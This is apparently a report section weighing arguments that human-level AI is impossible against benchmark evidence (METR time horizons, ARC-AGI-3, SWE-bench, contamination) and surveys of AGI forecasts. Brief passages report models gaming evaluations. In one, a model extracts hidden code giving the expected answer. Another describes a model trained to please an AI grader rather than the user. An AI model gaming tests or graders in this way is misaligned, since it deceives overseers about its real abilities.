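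The step about guarantees is even weaker, because a model can be useful without a guarantee. Tomorrow's weather never exactly repeats a past day's, yet forecasts for tomorrow are good. Users of a model without a guarantee should expect some failures and be careful about relying on it where one failure would be terrible. But to show that the model will fail at most of what people do, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that the future differs from the past in ways that matter for those tasks, and by enough to make the model useless.

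### Universal approximation and Deutsch's principle

Defenders of AI sometimes reply with a theorem of their own. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, as closely as you like, if it has enough units. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network can reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith point out three limits:

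- The theorem says that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find them.
- It covers a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, whereas the situations that people face are open-ended and keep changing.
- It assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they think non-ergodic behaviour puts in doubt.

The first limit is real, and nobody should cite the theorem as proof that training will succeed. The other two are less serious. Eyes and ears pick up only a limited range of signals, however varied the world is. And if a person reacts differently to the same remark on Monday and Friday, we can treat the reaction as a function of everything the person has experienced so far, including the days in between. But that function would be enormously complicated, so training would be even less certain to find it.

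Landgrebe and Smith also give three answers to Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. First, they say the principle is a conjecture, as Deutsch accepted, and that modern physics doesn't support it. Second, a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of about 10²⁶ particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody can make those measurements. Third, they argue that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment.

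The answer about measurement is the strongest, and it shows that Deutsch's principle gives engineers no practical method. But it rests on the assumption that a useful simulation has to start from particles. Most of the tested predictions from the 2024 fruit fly model were correct, even though it used very crude neurons. A model of the human brain may need much more detail.

The answer about prediction concedes too much. Living people can't predict an open environment either, and an exact simulation of a person could do the same work as that person. If engineers had such a simulation, they would have human-level machine intelligence.

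In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli (2025) raises the related doubt that complexity may prevent neuroscientists from ever explaining behaviour in terms of brain measurements. This would limit neuroscience and perhaps brain emulation, but it would matter much less to an engineer who trains a network on examples without trying to explain the brain.

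### Whether a machine needs a complete model

Landgrebe and Smith write in their essay that a human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. If they are right, the brain is a physical system that copes with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it, and it is not obvious why a machine would need one.

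They would answer that a computer is different because it can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement models. But an algorithm can model something much simpler than the world it works in. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and reacts. A learning program contains instructions for adjusting itself when it makes a mistake, so its programmers don't have to know in advance what mistakes it will make.

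A thermostat does very little, and it works only because heaters reliably warm rooms, but people depend on regularities too. Evolution and childhood have also left people better prepared than Landgrebe and Smith suggest. That preparation took place in a past that never exactly matches the future, so if a mismatch were enough to make any learner fail, people would fail too.

Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) makes a similar objection to the first edition of the book. People have to act on incomplete models of the world, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act. Rapaport quotes the book's requirement that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. The book also objects that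 a machine might miss a pun, or respond to a cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport notes that a machine that didn't get puns might still rule the world, and people sometimes make both mistakes themselves.

He also notes that "cannot" may mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that no method could ever exist. The book claims the second and compares human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. But well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, and the book has no comparable law or proof against AI. According to Rapaport, it mostly argues that existing mathematics is inadequate, and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no sufficiently radical advance will come. Engineers also build things they can't fully model, and the book's own examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers.

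In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, but say that the necessary models can't be obtained in practice. They also "do not think" people can create mathematics that models complex systems as a whole. This is a prediction about what mathematicians will achieve. It may be correct, but it is much weaker than the claim that human-level AI is mathematically impossible.

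Critics also give two reasons why a partial model of human intelligence would not be enough. The first is that drugs and psychiatric illness can badly impair thinking while disturbing only part of the brain, so intelligent behaviour must need the whole system. But this shows only that the human brain needs those parts, not that every intelligent system does, just as an aeroplane needs its wings but a helicopter flies without any. The second is that much of human intelligence is unconscious practical skill, for which nobody could ever collect training data. However, machines can generate some of their own data by trial and error, as simulated hide-and-seek players did when they learned to ride on boxes. It is not yet known whether that would be enough for the skills of a nurse or a carpenter.

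Part of Landgrebe and Smith's essay discusses flaws in the tests that developers use to show progress, such as test questions that had leaked into the training data. They say it would be a mistake to treat these flaws as support for their thesis, because a bad test can't show that an ability is absent. They also accept that models still achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to avoid leaks.

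Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on any sequence of words that wasn't in their training data. Taken literally, this is false, because almost any conversation of a few hundred words is a new sequence, and language models can often answer sensibly. A more reasonable version is that machines can't cope with kinds of problem that are absent from their training. Researchers can test that by regularly writing new problems, as Landgrebe and Smith recommend. If scores on new kinds of problem stayed near zero for many years while scores on familiar kinds rose, that would be good evidence for their view.

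### Several conditions at once

A more modest objection is that general intelligence requires many different things, and that progress on one doesn't bring the others. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 conditions drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. They include connecting symbols to things in the world, reasoning about causes, having a body, passing on culture and taking part in institutions. Bakshi argues that none of them reduces to another, so neither a single advance in design nor simply continuing to build larger models will produce human-level AI.

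Long lists like this can make success look very unlikely. If a machine had to meet 23 conditions and had a 90 per cent chance of meeting each, independently of the rest, its chance of meeting them all would be about 9 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be about 79 per cent. But the chances are probably not independent, because the same method or money might help with several conditions.

Two distinct abilities can also have a common cause. Arithmetic doesn't reduce to reading, but one school can teach both. Similarly, one training method might improve both causal reasoning and the ability to connect words to the world, even if the two are distinct. Bakshi recognises that this needs testing and makes five predictions. One is that progress in connecting symbols to the world won't carry over to causal reasoning. A correlation above 0.7 between the two across at least ten families of leading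 models, all tested within a year, would count against this prediction. Another is that no single innovation will bring significant gains on three conditions at two or more levels, such as the computational and the institutional.

Bakshi says explicitly that the paper doesn't argue that human-level AI is impossible, and it doesn't predict when or whether such AI will arrive. If the paper is right, one breakthrough can't produce human-level AI, but a dozen breakthroughs at several companies over the same few years still could.

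Some of the conditions may also be necessary only for being like a person. Humans are the only example of general intelligence we have, and Bakshi concedes that the case for needing a body or a social life is weaker than the case for causal reasoning. The legal conditions are especially doubtful as limits on ability. Even if, as Bakshi writes, a machine whose symbols don't refer to the physical world couldn't be a witness or a party to a contract, it might still be able to draft the contract.

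## How computing went from single-purpose programs to general systems

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on kinds of problems that were missing from their training. The history of computing provides a partial check on this, since systems have needed less preparation for each new task over the decades. It is harder to judge how close this has brought them to general ability, because most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and several of the best-known ones have turned out to be faulty.

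### What made each generation more general

IBM engineers, advised by grandmasters, wrote rules for the chess computer Deep Blue to judge how good a position was. It applied them to as many as 200 million positions a second. That was enough to beat Kasparov, but the rules were no use for any other game.

Nobody managed to write good enough rules for judging positions in Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks that learned to judge positions, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting with only the rules of each game. This method was fairly general, but it had to train a separate network for each game, and each network, like Deep Blue, could play only one.

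Language models removed the need for a separate network for each task. Predicting the next word draws on many skills, because people write about almost everything. A network needs some French to predict the next word of a French sentence, and it will predict the last line of a worked sum better if it can do the sum. One set of weights picks up some of each skill. Users choose a task by describing it in ordinary words, so they can switch from translating a letter to summarising one without retraining the network. This step probably did more than any other to make systems general.

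A model trained only to predict text will imitate bad answers as readily as good ones. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks the answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make whatever led to the right answers more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

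Training by reward also produced "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1, in December 2024. The written working makes a big difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any working, and found that leading models such as GPT-5.5 had an even chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. That length of time has doubled only about once a year since 2019.

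Finally, developers connected models to tools. Software around the model lets it run programs or search files, feeds the results back to it and prompts it for the next action. A model working this way is called an agent. An agent can run the code it writes, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary, whereas a chatbot has to get its code right the first time.

Long tasks are difficult mainly because they offer many chances to make a mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, observes that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time. A small gain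 in reliability can therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks.

### Measuring agents by the length of the task

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate. The length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent takes, which is usually several times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that software can check. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success is

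P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

An even chance overall can be an average of very different success rates on individual tasks. METR originally measured GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

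| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

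The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of 228 tasks. (In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent.) On these figures, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

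The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to set an upper limit, and this model solved some of the hardest ones, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally for these reasons, although she works at METR and thinks her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

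A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that the tasks are unlike real work. They rarely involve other people or scarce resources, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. The first complaint casts doubt on the horizons more than on their growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. For poor timing to produce a false trend, the percentage error would have to grow with the length of the task, which is possible because METR estimated most of the longest times. The second complaint is more serious, because even accurate times wouldn't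 make the tasks realistic.

Cheating is a newer problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated these attempts that a single figure would have meant little.

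### Half the time is not very often

An employer wouldn't keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about four hours at an 80 per cent success rate, a quarter or less of its horizon at 50 per cent.

The formula for the curve gives a rough estimate of the horizon at higher success rates. If the horizons are exactly 16 hours at 50 per cent and 4 hours at 80 per cent, β is 1, and the horizon at 99 per cent is 16 hours divided by 99, or just under ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and small flaws in those tasks could change the result. The ten-minute figure is only an illustration, but it is probably a better guide than the 16 hours for work where one failure in a hundred is too many.

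Some tests now measure reliability directly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model answered 62.5 per cent of questions about real spreadsheets and financial reports correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard, that would correspond to a 91 per cent success rate on a single attempt. Such a model would be very useful to an analyst, but risky to use without checking its work.

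Not every task requires high reliability, though. A mathematician looking for a proof or a burglar looking for an open window needs to succeed only once. An agent that fails nine times out of ten can still be valuable, or dangerous, if its failures have minor consequences and its successes are easy to recognise.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and research mathematics

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. The player enters a small game-like world without instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its worlds, but the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent.

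In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9 per cent using a harness with OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, with those tools, Astra took 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than people did on average.

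The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The other score is more relevant to people who buy or fear an AI system, because they will face the model together with its tools. Testing the two together still tests the model, just as an exam that allows notepads still tests the people taking it. The gap of 37 points suggests that the model alone was weak at keeping track of a long task, and that fairly ordinary software could make up for much of that weakness.

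The foundation says a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. Most workplaces are more open and less predictable.

FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take specialists a long time and have answers that software can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected the test and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Its corrections affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, but no plausible correction could account for so large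 a rise.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat what they have read. But they come from problems with definite answers, where training by reward works best.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports and requests from public software projects. The model passes if its changes to the code satisfy the project's automatic tests. Companies long advertised their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting its scores. As Landgrebe and Smith recount, its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions without looking anything up, which strongly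 suggests that their training data contained those solutions, a problem researchers call contamination.

Tests that reject correct work lower the score, while leaked answers raise it, so simply marking the score down would not correct it. The auditors looked at problems on which models did badly, so the 59.4 per cent they found faulty can't be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark. Their findings show that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16 per cent, are faulty.

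Landgrebe and Smith contrast these scores with those on SWE-bench Pro, which draws partly on private commercial code to make leaks less likely. When it was released, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while similar models scored more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the Pro tasks were also longer and harder, but they still call the contrast striking and link it to an inability to cope with novel situations.

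The 23 per cent figure is out of date. The best score on SWE-bench Pro has since risen to 80.3 per cent, which shouldn't have happened if the earlier score reflected a fixed limit on handling unfamiliar code. But the higher score isn't safe to rely on either, because OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro and retracted its support for the test. So neither score shows whether models can handle unfamiliar code.

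Contamination is also difficult to detect. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the hidden option, probably because the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no detection method that worked consistently across different kinds of contamination.

Companies can also raise a score without any leak. Some tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the version that did best. Even if the versions were equally good, one would have scored higher than the rest by chance.

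The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years. It recommends tests with new questions every month, tests that software generates on the spot, and secret questions under strict control, all run by people outside the companies. These tests would deal with leaked questions, but secret questions can be much tidier than real work.

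### Real work and open-ended research

A program can pass an automatic test without doing the job well. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because their quality was poor or they broke the project's conventions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed real tasks for the company's researchers without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

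METR's newer tests, also from November, use an expanded set of tasks and give a much longer horizon (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, at least ten times as long as the real tasks of two to four hours on which OpenAI's agents succeeded less than half the time.

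Much of this gap may come from how people estimate the length of a task. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but finds larger gaps when agents must succeed 80 per cent of the time. He calculates that they do so only on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google, and 16 minutes at OpenAI after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

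Real work is also an imperfect measure of progress, because the tasks can change over time. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's report, mentions the company's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The success rates would understate progress if staff now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to keep the tasks that models tend to fail.

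Research is a harder test still, because it requires deciding what is worth doing and whether the result is any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents can't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

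Two cases is a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer strictly. But METR's new tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and the staff judged none of them useful. That result would be more informative if we knew what share of human proposals the same staff reject. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

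### General ability or a growing collection of skills

These results fit two accounts. In the first, AI systems are steadily approaching general ability, and the remaining gaps are just the last to close. In the second, developers are training skills into the systems one at a time, and the systems remain weak at anything they haven't been trained to do.

The first account explains why improvement has been so broad. METR found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, though the horizons varied widely. On a test of everyday tasks such as planning meals and finding a kindergarten, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 49.3 per cent in December 2025 to 80 per cent in September 2026, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Even judgement seems to be improving. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing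 evaluations, but it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

The second explains the gaps better. In early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on the first version of the ARC puzzles and 0.37 per cent on the third. Ordinary people can do both, so the model's ability was much less general than the first score implied. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This suggests that a model trained by reward to exercise judgement may learn to please the grader instead.

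The everyday test also fits the second account better than it first appears to, because companies use such tests both to measure and to improve their models. The same caution applies to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on scores on well-specified tests.

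The most informative score is a model's first one on a kind of task that its developers haven't prepared it for. More high scores on existing tests won't settle the matter, because both accounts predict them. Independent researchers could invent several new kinds of task each year, including some that software can't check, and keep them secret. People and models would then attempt the same tasks, and experts would judge the work without knowing who or what had done it. It would be strong evidence of convergence if the models' first scores came closer to people's every year. If scores on each new kind of task started near zero and improved only after developers could practise on it, that would support the idea of a growing collection of skills.

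ARC-AGI-3 followed the second pattern, so that account looks somewhat better for now. But the best score on the standard harness rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months. If a company can close any gap that quickly, it may eventually build a machine that does the full range of human work by adding one skill at a time. The most important gaps are therefore the ones that training by reward can't easily close. If a model with no special training designed evaluations that METR's staff adopted as often as they adopt each other's, it would be very hard to keep describing such systems as collections of separate skills.

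## Forecasts of when machines will reach human level

Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence range from 2027 to the end of this century. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different kinds of machine. Their dates also come from different sources: surveys of researchers, pooled judgements of experienced forecasters, extrapolations of measured trends, and company targets.

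### Asking researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, mainly asking when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the combined answer as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

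The survey's strengths are its size and consistent wording. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. About 10 per cent of those invited answered. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. Skill at building AI systems also doesn't necessarily make researchers good at predicting how those systems will develop.

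There is direct evidence that the answers are unreliable. In the same survey, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the date for an even chance was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. But occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, and the second date shouldn't be later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND study, treats full automation as a matter of deployment as well as capability. Deployment shouldn't explain the gap here, though, because AI Impacts told respondents to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps respondents think of a list of tests when they read "every task" and of surgeons and plumbers when they read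 "every occupation".

Even with the definition fixed, the phrasing of the question affects the forecast. Some respondents name the year when the chance will reach a given level, while others give the chance for a given year. The RAND study reports that such differences can move the result by ten to 15 years. The result also depends on how analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves. If half the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2135, the averaged curve would stay at 50 per cent for a hundred years, and an analyst could report almost any date in between.

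An older survey also makes the recent shift look less dramatic. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, who gave an even chance of human-level machines by 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The latest AI Impacts date falls within the 2040 to 2050 range. However, the earlier survey had different respondents and a less demanding definition of human level, since a machine only had to do most professions as well as a typical person.

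### Panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists and others, along with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting current events. It counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale to the public, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as those professionals. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from April and May 2026, the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it comes after 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

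Newspapers tend to leave out the condition attached to the forecast. Multiplying the two medians, which is only a rough method, gives a 40 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050 and a 50 per cent chance only by the late 2050s.

The panellists were also predicting each other's judgments, because the question was whether more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 and a decade of argument about it should have answered 2050. The institute had earlier presented such answers as plain probabilities in a report it then corrected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. In the institute's account of the 2026 survey, a footnote defines AGI by the top human performance instead of the 90th percentile.

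Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a probability and change it later. It combines the forecasts and scores people when a question is settled. In late July 2026, its users expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The weaker system has to pass a conversational test, do well at school-leaving mathematics and a language puzzle, and learn an old video game. The stronger one must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. These precise criteria make it possible to settle the question, but a machine could meet all of them and still be unable to run a six-month project.

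Forecasters with a good record on elections or wars may not predict machine intelligence as well. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this point about three groups chosen for their skill at predicting near-term events. The advantage of a forecasting platform is that its forecast can change the day after a surprising result, while AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest survey answers.

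### Extending a trend

A trend forecast needs a starting measurement, a growth rate and a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, as METR measured it in May 2026. If the threshold is a year of full-time work, about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double a little over nine times. A model will reach it in mid-2029 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in 2031 if it doubles every 196 days, the average rate since 2019. Naam puts the current horizon at about four hours, which would change these dates by only a month or two.

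Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to human-level ability, though. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used time horizons to predict when there would be an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had newer data, and he had also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut may have been sensible, but he based it on his judgement of the model, not on the trend.

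In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it's unclear which horizon would mark an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They came to prefer measuring how much AI speeds up a company's programmers.

In their most recent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a further milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

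The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

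That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. On the same conversion, the speed-up from AI could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. It is also odd to rely on the 4 per cent of the model's runs that matched what happened. If the model failed because it left something out, those runs may be right by accident. Lifland and colleagues discuss what went wrong and say they couldn't reach strong conclusions.

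The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group has moved its forecast in the right direction but too far. He gives a superhuman researcher in 2027 a somewhat under 50 per cent chance, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Companies' targets

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company partly controls whether it meets this target, since it decides how much computing power to use and what counts as success. Even a fully successful automated researcher would fall short of human-level intelligence as this report uses the term, because AI research is only one kind of intellectual work.

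Company leaders have also made broader predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Company leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else, but they also need investors. 80,000 Hours notes that their definition of AGI is unclear.

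| Forecast or target | What has to exist | Date | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | 2027 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | October 2025 |
| Kokotajlo | AI that a company would choose over its software engineers | Mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system that passes a set of tests | August 2028 | July 2026 |
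| Metaculus, stronger question | Harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than top-tenth professionals at nearly all desk work | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 |

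The first four rows are about AI research, programming or a few tests. The 2027 and 2050 dates are for different events, so the 23-year gap between them doesn't show how much the experts disagree.

### The record so far

The famous early predictions expected human-level machines far too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. The statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before 2000. More recently, Gizmodo reports, Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which was also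 wrong unless he meant an unusually lenient test.

Forecasts of narrower results have often erred the other way, underestimating progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the best time horizon at 80 per cent success would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, but if the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours less than six months after May. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

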